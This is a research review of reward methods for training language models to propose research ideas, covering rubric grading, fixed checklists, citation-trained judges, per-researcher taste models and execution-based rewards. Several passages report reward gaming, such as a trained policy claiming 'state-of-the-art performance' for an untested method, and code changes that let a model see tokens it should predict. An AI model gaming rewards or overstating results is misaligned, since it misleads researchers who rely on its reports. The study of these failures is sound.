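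Goel and colleagues tested self-grading on a smaller model with about 4 billion parameters. Claude-4-Sonnet, a held-out grader, judged that the model's plans satisfied 12.0% of rubric items before training and 21.7% after training on scores from a frozen copy of itself. Self-grading would be especially useful to developers of the most capable models, who have no stronger model to use as a grader.

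The rubric lists what the grader should look for, but the grader still has to judge whether the plan's answer is good. Locally run models were often too lenient, so the researchers had the grader list the plan's weaknesses before scoring any items. The grader's judgement also stays at the level of the starting model while the policy improves, and late in training its scores kept rising after a stronger grader's scores had stopped rising.

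### One rubric, item by item

The argument for rubrics holds only if the rubric items are requirements of the goal. If they describe the paper's particular method, the reward again partly measures resemblance to one published idea.

Goel and colleagues print one rubric in full, for the goal of designing a system that improves the documentation of software tools for language models, using feedback from the models' attempts to use those tools. The rubric's wording is so close to that of *From Exploration to Mastery* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) that it almost certainly comes from that paper. The paper's system, DRAFT, repeatedly tries out a tool, analyses what happened and rewrites the documentation.

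| | What the item requires | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full automation | The goal |
| 2 | Repeated updates based on models' use of the tools | The goal |
| 3 | Correction of inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate documentation | The goal |
| 4 | Scaling to many tools without much greater cost | Mostly the goal, which asks for scalability |
| 5 | Keeping up as the tools change | The goal |
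| 6 | Trial and error that simulates how people learn to use tools | The authors' method |
| 7 | Diverse exploration of possible uses | The authors' method |
| 8 | Stopping when consecutive versions of the documentation agree | The authors' method |
| 9 | Handling complex parameter settings and errors | Not in the goal, but reasonable for most plans |
| 10 | Working with different language models | Not in the goal, but reasonable for most plans |

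Goel and colleagues describe the first half of the rubric as explicit requirements and the second half as unstated but important features. The second description fits items 9 and 10, although Qu and colleagues also discuss both. Items 6, 7 and 8 come closer to describing DRAFT, which generates uses for a tool and tries them, rejects a trial that is too similar to earlier ones, and stops when a new version of the documentation barely differs from the last.

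A plan that the untrained model wrote for this goal shows the effect. It proposed recording how language models use the tools in ordinary work, looking for mismatches with the documentation, and having a model write corrections. Claude-4-Sonnet passed it on items 1, 2, 3 and 5, for a score of 0.4. The plan failed item 4 because it named software for distributing the work but gave too little detail on how to limit the cost, which is the kind of empty claim the guidelines should catch. It failed item 6 because it proposed monitoring the tools passively rather than experimenting with them. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro each passed it on only two items, and all three graders failed it on every item from 6 to 10.

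Some of this criticism is deserved. Gemini's assessment is right that passive monitoring will never reveal a feature documented so poorly that no model tries it. Trial and error would fix this, but so might comparing the documentation with a formal specification that lists every feature. A plan that added such a comparison would deal with the problem and still fail item 6. Both solutions would satisfy an item that required a way to find problems in features nobody has used.

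This kind of leakage does less damage than a single reference idea does. A plan that satisfies everything except items 6, 7 and 8 scores 0.7, whereas Salimi and colleagues' yes-or-no reward would give it 0 if its core method did not match the reference. But GRPO can magnify the effect of a single item. Suppose all eight plans in a group satisfy the same four items, and two of them also satisfy item 6. Those two get a reward of 0.5 and the rest get 0.4, which gives advantages of about 1.73 and −0.58. The right and wrong answers in the multiplication example had the same advantages, so GRPO would reinforce trial and error as strongly as it reinforced the correct answer, 408.

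The instructions for extracting the rubrics partly explain the leakage. Goel and colleagues told Llama-4-Maverick to leave out minor details of the paper's solution, because other solutions might be valid, but also to write goals that test whether another researcher could come up with the paper's specific insight. When that insight is a method, an item that tests for it will favour that method. The selection step may add to the leakage, because an item that describes the paper's method is easy for the paper's own solution to satisfy. Claude-4-Sonnet grades that solution against the rubric and favours examples where it scores well. The lay summary of the 2026 conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* says that the rubrics contain features the scientists reported as important "for their proposed solution or experiment plan", which is a looser standard than including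 only what any good plan needs.

### How good the rubrics are

The best evidence on how common leakage is comes from 25 machine-learning experts, who rated the rubric items for 100 goals from 1 to 5, with three experts for each goal. A 5 meant that a plan without the feature would not be good, a 4 that the feature was likely to be necessary, and a 3 that it was a design choice or a desirable extra, where a good plan might take another approach. The average rating was 4.3, and 84% of items were rated 4 or 5.

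On average, between one and two of the ten items in each rubric were unnecessary. In the printed example, three items seem to describe the authors' method, so that example may be worse than most. The experts may also have judged too many items necessary, because an item such as "ensure diversity in exploration" sounds sensible on first reading and they did not have to look for a good plan without it. Asking them to write such a plan would be a stricter test.

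The 84% measures only precision, the share of accepted items that deserved acceptance. It doesn't measure recall, the share of important requirements that made it into the rubric. A model that extracts ten items from one paper can miss a relevant criterion. The general guidelines only partly compensate, because the grader applies them only to the parts of the plan that address an existing item.

Goel and colleagues also measured how much each part of the reward contributes. They removed either the rubric items or the general guidelines from the reward and trained the 4B policy on what remained, this time with the 30B model as grader. Claude-4-Sonnet then scored the resulting plans using both the rubric items and the guidelines.

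| Training reward | Rubric items satisfied |
|---|---|
| No training | 12.0% |
| General guidelines without the specific rubric | 20.9% |
| Specific rubric without the general guidelines | 19.8% |
| Both | 29.7% |

Both parts of the reward matter, and about half of the total gain came without any requirements specific to the goal. However, the comparison favours the full reward, because the final test uses the same combination of items and guidelines. To check for this bias, the researchers had language models compare the plans without a rubric. These judges preferred the policy trained with both parts in 63% of comparisons with the guidelines-only version and 69% with the rubric-only version. But they usually rated its plans as less feasible, preferring them on feasibility in only 16% and 29% of cases.

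There is some evidence that the policy learns more than the habits of particular authors. A policy trained only on medical papers satisfied 15% more rubric items on machine-learning goals than the starting model. It cannot have learned machine-learning researchers' favourite methods from medical papers, so it presumably learned something about planning in general, such as giving details and reasons.

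### A fixed checklist with written feedback

A developer can avoid leakage altogether by using the same requirements for every idea. *EvoIdeator* (2026), from Huawei and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, does this and takes only a research question from each paper. The policy, another 4B Qwen model, receives the question with a short literature review and writes a proposal. A judge model then checks the proposal against nine fixed items. Five are "primary": grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, a plan for handling risks, and a method that can test the claim. The other four are layout, writing, innovation and length.

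The judge scores each item separately as 0 or 1, so that fluent writing does not raise the score for feasibility. For each failed item it also quotes the offending passage, describes what is wrong and suggests a correction. The policy uses these comments to revise its proposal, and the judge scores it again. If r is the score of one draft, the reward for a sequence of K drafts is:

R = r(draft 1) + r(draft 2) + … + r(draft K)

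Unlike in DeepInnovator, a better first draft adds to the total, so the policy has no reason to start badly.

The scoring of each draft is harder to defend. The researchers call it "lexicographic", which means that primary items should take strict priority over secondary ones, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before considering the next. The published formula is:

r = number of primary items satisfied, if that number is at least 4

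r = number of all items satisfied, otherwise

As printed, this can penalize improvement. The last column below gives an alternative that does enforce the priority, because one primary item outweighs all four secondary items combined.

| Primary items satisfied | Secondary items satisfied | r as printed | 5 × primary + secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 29 |

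A proposal with three primary strengths can lose three points by adding a fourth, a sound method, and a perfect proposal scores lower than a flawed one. The training code may differ from the printed formula. If the code matches the formula, the problem probably arose often, because the trained policy's revised proposals satisfied 3.2 primary items on average, close to the point where the score drops.

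Written feedback helped with revision. The researchers trained one version of the policy with feedback and another without, and their first drafts were about equally good. After one revision, the version with feedback had improved its drafts and the other had not. But the untrained model improved by about as much when it received the same feedback. Training therefore seems to have produced better first drafts without making the policy better at using criticism. The comments also tell the policy which checklist items it failed and how to fix them, so a higher checklist score is not strong evidence of a better idea. The evaluation used only model judges.

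A fixed checklist also cannot include requirements specific to a particular goal. It can require a realistic evaluation plan, but not test problems the model has never seen. The ablation by Goel and colleagues suggests that leaving out such requirements hurts results, though they measured the effect with rubrics of their own design.

### What rubrics leave to people

Goel and colleagues leave judgements of novelty and value to human researchers, who express what they want in the research goal, and do not claim that their reward can identify a new or important idea. None of the seven guidelines requires the plan to be new, and a careful application of a well-known method could satisfy every item in many rubrics. Under the earlier definition of creativity, the reward covers part of value, mainly whether a plan is sound and practical, but not novelty.

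*EvoIdeator* includes innovation in its checklist, but the judge receives only the proposal and the requirement, not the literature review. The judge can check whether the proposal describes something as new and makes a plausible case for it, but must rely on its own memory to tell whether someone has already done it. After revision, 47% of the trained policy's proposals passed this item, compared with 41% for the untrained model and 60% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers attribute the weak result to the lower priority of secondary items such as this one.

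The choice of goal matters at least as much. In training, every goal comes from a paper whose authors had already decided the problem was worth their time. Once the policy is in use, a researcher has to make that decision, and a plan can meet every requirement of a goal that wasn't worth pursuing.

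## The case for learning what researchers value

Researchers regularly judge which work is worthwhile when they review papers, choose which ones to cite, and decide what to work on next. Developers can train a reward model to predict these judgements and use its predictions to score new ideas.

Learning what researchers value requires a large record of past judgements, but no reference idea or rubric for each prompt. For the question about making language models reason more reliably, the reward model could compare the sampling plan with the causal plan without knowing which one a published paper had used, and it could rate a third plan above both. The score is also meant to reflect an idea's importance.

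### Learning from peer reviews

In *Learning to Generate Research Idea with Dynamic Control* (2024), Li, Jing and colleagues trained separate reward models for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness, taking some of the labels from peer reviews. Separate scores let a developer see when a gain in novelty reduces feasibility, which a single rating would hide.

In *AlphaResearch*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 24,445 ICLR review records to predict a single rating, the average reviewer score, from a paper's abstract. A score above 5.5, the midpoint between rejection and acceptance, counts as positive.

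On 100 papers from the following year, the model put 72% on the correct side of that line. Three researchers with reviewing experience scored 65%, and GPT-5 scored 53%. With only 100 papers, the margin of error on the 72% is about 9 percentage points, so the model may be no better than the researchers.

Yu and colleagues used these scores to filter ideas in a search for better solutions to mathematical problems, such as packing circles tightly, rather than to train a policy. The reward model discards low-scoring ideas before another model turns them into programs. Of the 151 ideas it rejected, 108 failed to execute and 43 ran successfully. The filter can therefore save computing time, but it also discards ideas that produce working programs. These numbers don't show how many good ideas it lost, because a program that runs isn't necessarily a good algorithm.

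Few fields publish their reviews, but every field has citations.

### Citations as an answer key for the judge

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, train a judge to predict which of two papers has more citations. They call the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact "scientific taste", and define a paper's potential impact as the citations it can expect over all future years:

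I(p) = E[c(1)] + E[c(2)] + E[c(3)] + …

Here c(t) is the number of new citations in year t, and E means the expected value. The sum is infinite for a paper that people never stop citing, so the researchers compare two papers by the difference between their running totals. If one paper's expected count is 12 citations a year and another's is 10, both totals are infinite, but the first paper's lead grows by two a year. Nobody can observe future citations, so the training labels use the counts from the day the researchers collected them.

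The dataset contains 720,341 pairs drawn from 2.1 million arXiv papers. Both papers in a pair belong to the same subject category and appeared at about the same time, so neither has more citations just because it is older or in a busier field. Their citation counts must differ by at least 8, and by at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 20 and 12 citations qualifies, but one with 100 and 75 doesn't because the difference is only 25%. About 83% of the pairs come from physics.

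The judge reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and answers A or B. It earns a reward of 1 for choosing the more cited paper and 0 otherwise, and GRPO trains it on those rewards. Citation counts provide reference answers for training the judge, even though the policy that later writes ideas has none.

Tong and colleagues show the judge each test pair in both orders and count the pair as correct only if both answers are right, so random guessing would score 25%.

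| What the judge predicts | Pairs | 4B model, before and after training | 30B model, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 58.1%, 77.3% | 69.7%, 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 64.7%, 80.9% | 71.7%, 83.1% |
| ICLR review scores | 611 | 65.3%, 79.4% | 76.8%, 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 70.5%, 82.6% | 78.1%, 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 53.1%, 56.3% | 65.0%, 70.6% |

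The trained 30B model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, which scored 81.6% on the main test, by only 11 pairs in 1,000. That gap could be chance, but the improvement from training is much larger. Memorization of famous papers can't by itself explain the trained model's accuracy, because it scored 81.4% on 194 pairs that appeared after its starting model was released.

However, most of these tests leave out closely matched papers. In the main test, the papers in each pair differ by at least 32 citations and by at least half of the higher count, a wider gap than in training. Each ICLR pair compares a paper from the top tenth of review scores with one from the bottom tenth. A policy that writes several ideas for one prompt will probably produce ideas much closer in quality, and the judge may be much less accurate at comparing those.

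### A tournament between ideas

The policy receives the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and proposes a follow-up study, also as a title and abstract. It writes eight proposals for each paper. The judge compares every proposal with every other, 28 comparisons in all, and answers the same question about citations, with an instruction to suppose that both papers appeared at the same time. A proposal's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

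reward = wins ÷ (group size − 1)

Tong and colleagues used the 4B judge for this, not the more accurate 30B one.

With a group of four, there are six comparisons. Suppose the judge ranks the ideas consistently:

| Idea | Beats | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C and D | 1 | 1.34 |
| B | C and D | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| C | D | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | None | 0 | −1.34 |

The judge's rankings can also be inconsistent. If it ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, and ranks all three above D, then A, B and C each get a reward of 0.67 and D gets 0. Their advantages are 0.58 each, and D's is −1.73. The inconsistency cancels out among the top three, so training favors them equally and discourages D.

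Tong and colleagues argue that comparing two ideas is easier and more reliable than scoring one alone. A win rate is also easier to interpret than a rating such as 0.65, which has no fixed meaning.

The rewards in a group always average 0.5, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. Four excellent ideas earn the same average reward as four useless ones, so the average cannot show developers whether the policy is improving. This matters less during training, where GRPO subtracts the group's average from any reward, than afterwards, when a user has one idea and wants to know whether to spend a year on it.

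The tournament also exaggerates small differences, as GRPO already does with ratings, because a consistent ranking of four ideas produces the advantages in the table above even when the ideas are almost identical.

Some of the benefit comes from the tournament itself, without any citation data. When the researchers used the untrained 4B model as the judge, a panel of language models preferred ideas from the resulting 30B policy to those from the starting model in 73.0% of comparisons. With the trained judge, the figure was 81.5%.

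### Whether citations measure worth

Tong and colleagues defend citations by appealing to the philosopher David Hume, who held that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. But anyone who publishes a paper can add a citation, and researchers cite papers to criticize them, to acknowledge a dataset or because others cite them. A citation shows that someone had a use for a paper, which is related to the paper's worth but not the same.

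Famous authors attract citations too. The judge doesn't see names, but it might recognize a leading laboratory from its subject or style. To test this, the researchers formed 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and had the same subject category and quarter of the year. They also formed 245 pairs on closely related topics, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 between the two papers' titles and abstracts. Training raised the accuracy of the 4B and 30B models by 8.3 to 11.8 points on both sets, so the judge has learned something beyond who wrote a paper and its broad topic.

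These controls do less to correct for fashion. Two papers on training language models can be this similar even though one uses a technique that hundreds of groups are about to adopt. Spotting such a technique early is arguably part of good taste, but a policy rewarded for it will steer researchers towards subjects that are already becoming crowded and will seldom propose work on a neglected one.

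Tong and colleagues take the result on online attention as evidence that the judge's skill carries over to other measures of what a community values. They also acknowledge that the attention score doesn't measure scientific quality. A judge that had only learned what becomes popular would do well on it too. The ICLR result is better evidence that the judge recognizes quality, because reviewers score a submission after reading it, but it covers only the best and worst submissions.

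Citations also arrive slowly. The 2025 papers had about 7 to 19 months to collect theirs, so the test on them measures early popularity. Merton's neglected discoveries would have lost almost every comparison until someone rediscovered them. Tong and colleagues concede this and suggest modelling how citations develop over time. That might identify papers that gain attention late, but it would not help with papers that nobody has noticed yet.

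Another mismatch is that the policy supplies only an idea, while people cite finished papers. A modest idea may collect many citations because its authors ran careful experiments and released good software, and a better idea may get none because its authors tested it badly.

### Judging an idea together with its goal

In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) try to separate the idea from the finished paper. They took about 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024 and had a language model extract each paper's research goal and a description of its idea, without the results. They then sorted the papers into five levels by citations per year. A paper with 60 citations after four years has 15 a year, which puts it in the "high" level.

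| Level | Citations per year | Reward for an idea predicted to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or very low | Up to about 0.32 | 0 |
| Low | 0.32 to 5 | 1.25 |
| Medium | 5 to 15 | 2.5 |
| High | 15 to 40 | 3.75 |
| Very high | 40 or more | 5 |

Their 8-billion-parameter reward model reads a goal and an idea and predicts the level. It was exactly right for 48.0% of the test papers and within one level for 90.6%. GPT-5 was exactly right for 27.7%, and guessing would be exactly right for about 20%.

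A predicted level, unlike a win rate, is meaningful outside its group. If all four ideas for a goal are predicted to be "low", developers can see that the policy is doing badly by this measure. However, the policy learns nothing from that group because all the rewards are the same.

Kale and colleagues criticize the pairs used by Tong and colleagues because the two papers in a pair pursue different goals, so a judge can succeed by recognizing a popular topic or an impressive description of results. Their own data only partly solve this problem. Each goal comes with only the idea from its own paper, so the reward model is never trained on two ideas for the same goal that had different outcomes. It may be predicting many levels from the goal alone, since the goal reveals the topic. Such predictions would help little in training, where all four ideas in a group share one goal. Testing the reward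 model with the idea removed would show how much of its accuracy depends on the idea.

The same five levels apply to every branch of computer science, so a paper in a busy area can reach "high" more easily than an equally good paper in a quiet one. Pairing papers within a category reduces this bias. Kale and colleagues themselves warn that citations may reflect popularity, institutional advantage and dominant research paradigms.

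### Ideas written to please the judge

Both reward models learned from papers whose authors had done the research they described. When a published abstract reports a large improvement, the improvement is usually real, and other researchers may cite the paper for it. A policy can write the same sentence without running an experiment. If a reward model has learned to associate such claims with citations, the policy can earn a higher reward by making them.

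In one example from Kale and colleagues, the goal is to detect photographs and masks that people use to fool face-recognition systems. The trained policy describes a method that nobody has built, yet claims "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets". The untrained model's idea for the same goal makes no such claim. One example doesn't show how often the policy makes such claims, and it may have started making them in an earlier training stage, when it learned to imitate descriptions of published ideas. Either way, the claim isn't evidence of a better idea.

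Over-optimization becomes a risk once a policy writes to score well with a judge. We can learn little about this risk from the judge's accuracy on published papers, because their authors weren't writing for that judge.

Even without such pressure, a judge can have trouble telling a tested idea from an untested one. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports a blind study of 26 pairs, each with one idea that its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. A judge that read only the final text rated the untested version higher in ten pairs. Some of those ten rewrites may have been better, but there were no results to show it.

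### One researcher's preferences

Reviews and citations average over many people, but researchers differ in what they want from an idea. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a separate reward model for each researcher and includes several defences against ideas written to score highly with that model.

One study collected 400 real requests for research ideas and had five language models write one idea for each, which gave 2,000 ideas. Two PhD researchers rated every idea from −2 to 2. Three language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) also rated the ideas in the role of researchers. The study then trained a separate reward model with 27 billion parameters on each rater's scores.

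The training method mainly teaches the reward model to rank the five ideas for a request. It converts a researcher's ratings into target shares, each proportional to e^(rating ÷ 0.5). If the ratings are 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1, the favourite gets about 85% and the runner-up about 12%. The reward model learns to reproduce these shares, so identifying the favourite matters most. A smaller term in the training objective teaches it to match the ratings themselves, so five poor ideas should all score low.

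The table shows how often reward models trained on different people's ratings correctly ordered pairs of ideas that the PhD researchers had rated differently.

| Whose preferences | Model trained on their own ratings | Model trained on the other PhD researcher's | Models trained on a language model's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% to 67.1% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 45.8% to 62.0% |

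The two people's preferences had much in common, and a language model's ratings were a poor substitute for either person's. Part of that shortfall may come from a difference in inputs, since the models trained on language models' ratings also read a literature review. The advantage of using someone's own ratings is only two points for the first researcher, and it may be smaller than it looks for both, because Gu, Lin and colleagues chose which version of each reward model to keep using the same 80 requests on which they report results.

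The policy, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, then writes eight ideas for each request. A separate language model rewrites each idea in plain language, removing promotional phrases and unsupported certainty while keeping the scientific content. The reward model scores this neutral version, so confident wording should earn nothing, although GRPO still trains the policy on its original text. The full reward is:

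R = taste score − five quality penalties − format penalty − length penalty

Another language model, the quality judge, sets the five penalties by rating the original idea from 0 to 4 on faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. A rating of s gives a penalty of (4 − s) ÷ 4. Faithfulness includes not presenting hoped-for results as findings. An incorrect format adds a 2-point penalty. The length penalty is zero up to 2,000 characters, then rises steadily to 2 points at 4,000.

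Suppose an idea gets a taste score of 1.2 and quality ratings of 4, 2, 3, 3 and 4. The quality penalties are 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, which add up to 1. If the idea is in the right format and is 2,500 characters long, it loses another 0.5, so R = 1.2 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.3.

The general penalties can outweigh personal taste, because a PhD researcher's ratings span 4 points and the quality penalties alone can subtract 5. The training uses no KL penalty, so the rewriting and the other penalties have to prevent the policy from exploiting the reward model.

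Gu, Lin and colleagues tested these defences by removing one part at a time from the version trained for Terra. Terra then compared each reduced version's ideas with the full system's ideas on 76 new requests.

| Part removed | Comparisons won by the full system | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 of 76 | 90.8% |
| Taste reward model | 51 of 76 | 67.1% |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 of 76 | 59.2% |

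The version without the quality judge was still trained on a model of Terra's ratings, yet Terra rejected its ideas in nine out of ten comparisons. The policy may have found ideas that score well with the reward model but badly with Terra. But the quality judge also rates several of the same qualities as Terra, including novelty, feasibility and significance, so part of the full system's advantage may come from rating them a second time. Comparing the version without the judge to the untrained policy would help distinguish these explanations.

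The evidence for neutral rewriting is weak, since 76 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 45 to 31 about one time in seven. Terra made all of these comparisons, so they don't show which parts matter to a human researcher.

### Learning from fifteen comparisons

Few researchers will rate 2,000 ideas to get a personal reward model. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask each researcher for just 15 comparisons between research proposals. Their system only ranks proposals, but its scores could in principle serve as a reward for training a policy to write them.

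A language model first rates every proposal on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. The system then compares two proposals by weighting the differences:

U = w(1) × difference on criterion 1 + … + w(6) × difference on criterion 6 + adjustments

The adjustments come from rules that apply only in certain circumstances. If U is positive, the system predicts that the researcher will prefer the first proposal.

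Suppose the first proposal is one level more novel than the second but one level less parsimonious, and they are otherwise equal. A researcher with weights of 0.5 for novelty and 0.3 for parsimony would get a U of 0.2 and choose the first proposal. A researcher with weights of 0.2 and 0.6 would get −0.4 and choose the second.

The system first learns general weights and rules from hindsight. During training, a "teacher" model receives information about what happened after a proposal, such as results, later papers and citations. It uses this to identify why a "student" model misjudged the proposal, then revises the student's instructions. For example, if the student accepted an unsupported claim of novelty, the teacher can revise the instructions to require stronger evidence. A screening step rejects revisions that reveal the outcome, and the student never has access to later evidence when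 it judges a new proposal.

Hindsight seems to help with the general preferences. In a test with a smaller language model, the student's accuracy was 66.7% when the teacher had later evidence and 53.3% when it didn't. The published scores are all consistent with a test of 30 pairs, which would make the difference four pairs. The correct answers also came from a panel of language models that had seen the later evidence, not from researchers.

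The 15 comparisons then adjust the weights and add personal rules. Fan, Wang and colleagues tested the result on seven researchers in quantum algorithms, with ten new pairs each, and gave more weight to choices the researchers were confident about. The personalized system scored 0.693, compared with 0.642 for the best alternative method. But the general preferences alone scored 0.680, so personalization added the equivalent of about one more correct answer in 70.

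Two of the researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs, and the personal rules helped to predict those choices. On average, though, what the system had learned about researchers in general was almost as useful as what it had learned about each one. Similarly, each PhD researcher's ratings in *TIGER* were a good predictor of the other's. These results favour learning from the community, at least among close colleagues. The ratings that Bao and colleagues gathered suggest that agreement may be weaker across fields.

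## The case for rewarding only experimental results

Comparison with a reference idea, rubric grading and learned preferences all score an idea before anyone has tried it. Advocates of execution rewards think these scores mislead, because an idea can look promising and then fail when tested. They would test the idea experimentally and base the reward on the measured result.

### What happened when researchers tested the ideas

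The main evidence comes from *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), a study in which 43 researchers each carried out one idea for a new way of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, had written the other 24. The researchers chose their preferred topics but received an idea at random, without learning where it came from. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method.

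Another 58 experts reviewed the papers, also without knowing the source of the ideas. Reviewers in an earlier study had scored the same ideas as proposals, so comparing the two sets of scores, each out of 10, shows how execution changed the ratings.

| | Human ideas, before and after | Model's ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9, 4.9 | 5.8, 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4, 4.5 | 5.7, 3.9 |
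| Effectiveness | 4.8, 4.8 | 6.0, 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6, 4.0 | 5.4, 3.4 |

The human ideas serve as a control. If reviewers simply scored finished papers more harshly than proposals, both groups' scores should have fallen equally, but scores for the model's ideas fell significantly further on all four measures.

The human ideas scored higher after execution, but this doesn't establish that they were better. With only 43 projects, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers who tested the model's ideas also spent less time on them (94 hours versus 113), although reviewers rated the code and its faithfulness to the original idea about the same for both groups.

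The written reviews help explain the drop. Reviewers of proposals often assumed the method would work, and some said the idea would be worth publishing if it did. Reviewers of the finished papers could see that a method barely beat a simpler one, or that it was expensive to run. The model also proposed some impractical studies. Six of its ideas included human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

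A judge that overrates ideas in general would not harm GRPO training, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score. But the judge must rank the ideas correctly, and Si and colleagues found that scores given before and after execution were mostly weakly correlated. For the excitement of the model's ideas, the correlation was moderately negative. A correlation based on 24 ideas is imprecise, but it gives little reason to train a policy on first impressions of excitement.

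The scores after execution are still reviewers' opinions. The study shows that reviewers judge ideas differently once they have seen results, but it does not show that a single measured number would be a good measure of an idea's quality.

People also can't carry out ideas fast enough for training. At 103 hours per idea, one person would need about 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work, to carry out a GRPO group of 128 ideas for a single update.

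### Automating the experiment

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the human researchers with an automated executor. It receives an idea in ordinary language, and a coding model writes ten versions of the change to an existing program needed to test it. If a version can't be applied to the program, the model can revise it up to twice. The executor sends the first version that can be applied to a computer with available GPUs (the processors used to train language models) and returns the experiment's result.

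They tried this on two problems. The pre-training task is to improve a program that teaches a small language model, with 124 million parameters, to predict text from the web. Each experiment runs for 25 minutes. Its result is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text that it hasn't seen, so a lower loss is better and the reward is:

reward = 1 ÷ loss

The post-training task is to improve on GRPO as a method for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. The reward is the highest accuracy the model reaches on a separate set of validation problems within a fixed time. On both tasks, an idea earns 0 if its code fails to run.

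Rewarding only experimental results avoids several problems with the other substitutes for a reference answer. A policy can choose any approach, including one that no paper has described, and it gets no reward for persuasive writing.

But to make the research scorable, Si, Yang and colleagues first had to choose the problem, the starting program, the data, the time limit and the measure of success. They also locked the code that measures the result. During early development, some changes to the pre-training program had let the model see the tokens it was supposed to predict, so they added a test that reveals one token at a time. In Simon's terms, they had turned an ill-structured problem into a well-structured one before the policy began, so the policy only had to find a way to improve the score.

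The reward also depends on how good the executor is. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote code that ran for 84% of its own ideas on the post-training task, but GPT-5 did so for only 42% of the same ideas. An idea can therefore earn 0 because the executor could not implement it.

### Search against reinforcement learning

Developers can use these results without training the policy. In evolutionary search, a language model writes a batch of ideas and the executor tests them. In the next round, the model reads earlier ideas and their results, then writes new ones. Some of these combine earlier ideas that beat the starting program, while the rest must differ from what the model has already tried. Combinations make up half of the new ideas at first and a larger share in later rounds.

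Si, Yang and colleagues ran ten rounds of this search with each of three models, Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

| | Starting program | Best idea from search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time needed to reach a set loss in pre-training | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in mathematics comes from a student on a Stanford course that set the same task. The search's lead of 0.6 points means little, because its score is the best of 500 results on the same validation problems. The winning idea was also fairly modest. It removed GRPO's clipping and a related correction, then tuned the settings. In pre-training, the search nearly halved the training time but remained far behind the best human programmers. Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas in later rounds, but the other two models soon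 stopped improving.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, using GRPO with groups of 256 ideas for mathematics and 128 for pre-training. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds in mathematics, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds in pre-training. The best reward in each round fluctuated without clearly improving.

Each search tested 500 ideas for mathematics and 800 for pre-training. Reinforcement learning tested about 10,000 and 8,700, so it did not fail for lack of experiments. However, the searches used stronger models, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

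### Why the average rose but the best result did not

The pre-training reward partly explains this. The starting program had a loss of 3.255, which gave a reward of 0.307. The best idea from the searches had a loss of 3.141, which gave a reward of 0.318. A major improvement therefore raised the reward by only 0.011, while code that failed to run lowered it by the full 0.307.

Under this reward, a policy can raise its average simply by proposing ideas that are easy to implement. If every idea that ran had merely matched the starting program, an average of 0.194 would mean that 63% of the ideas ran, and an average of 0.246 would mean that 80% did. The whole increase could have come from fewer failures. (Si, Yang and colleagues describe it as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066, but these numbers are just 1 divided by the average rewards, which count each failure as 0.)

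A group of four invented ideas shows what GRPO does with such rewards.

| Result of the idea | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Code fails | 0 | −1.73 |
| No improvement | 0.307 | 0.55 |
| Tiny improvement | 0.308 | 0.55 |
| As good as the best idea from the searches | 0.318 | 0.63 |

Training reinforces the best idea only slightly more than the one that achieved nothing. If ambitious ideas reach 0.318 when they run, but run only half the time, their advantage is 0.63 when they run and −1.73 when they don't. The average is (0.63 − 1.73) ÷ 2 = −0.55, so training makes the policy less likely to propose them.

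The policy's behaviour fits this explanation. It increasingly proposed versions of two simple changes, swapping one standard component for another or averaging several saved copies of the model. These made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start of pre-training and 119 of 128 by the end. The policy also wrote less and less reasoning before each idea. Ideas that followed long reasoning had failed more often, probably because they were more complicated.

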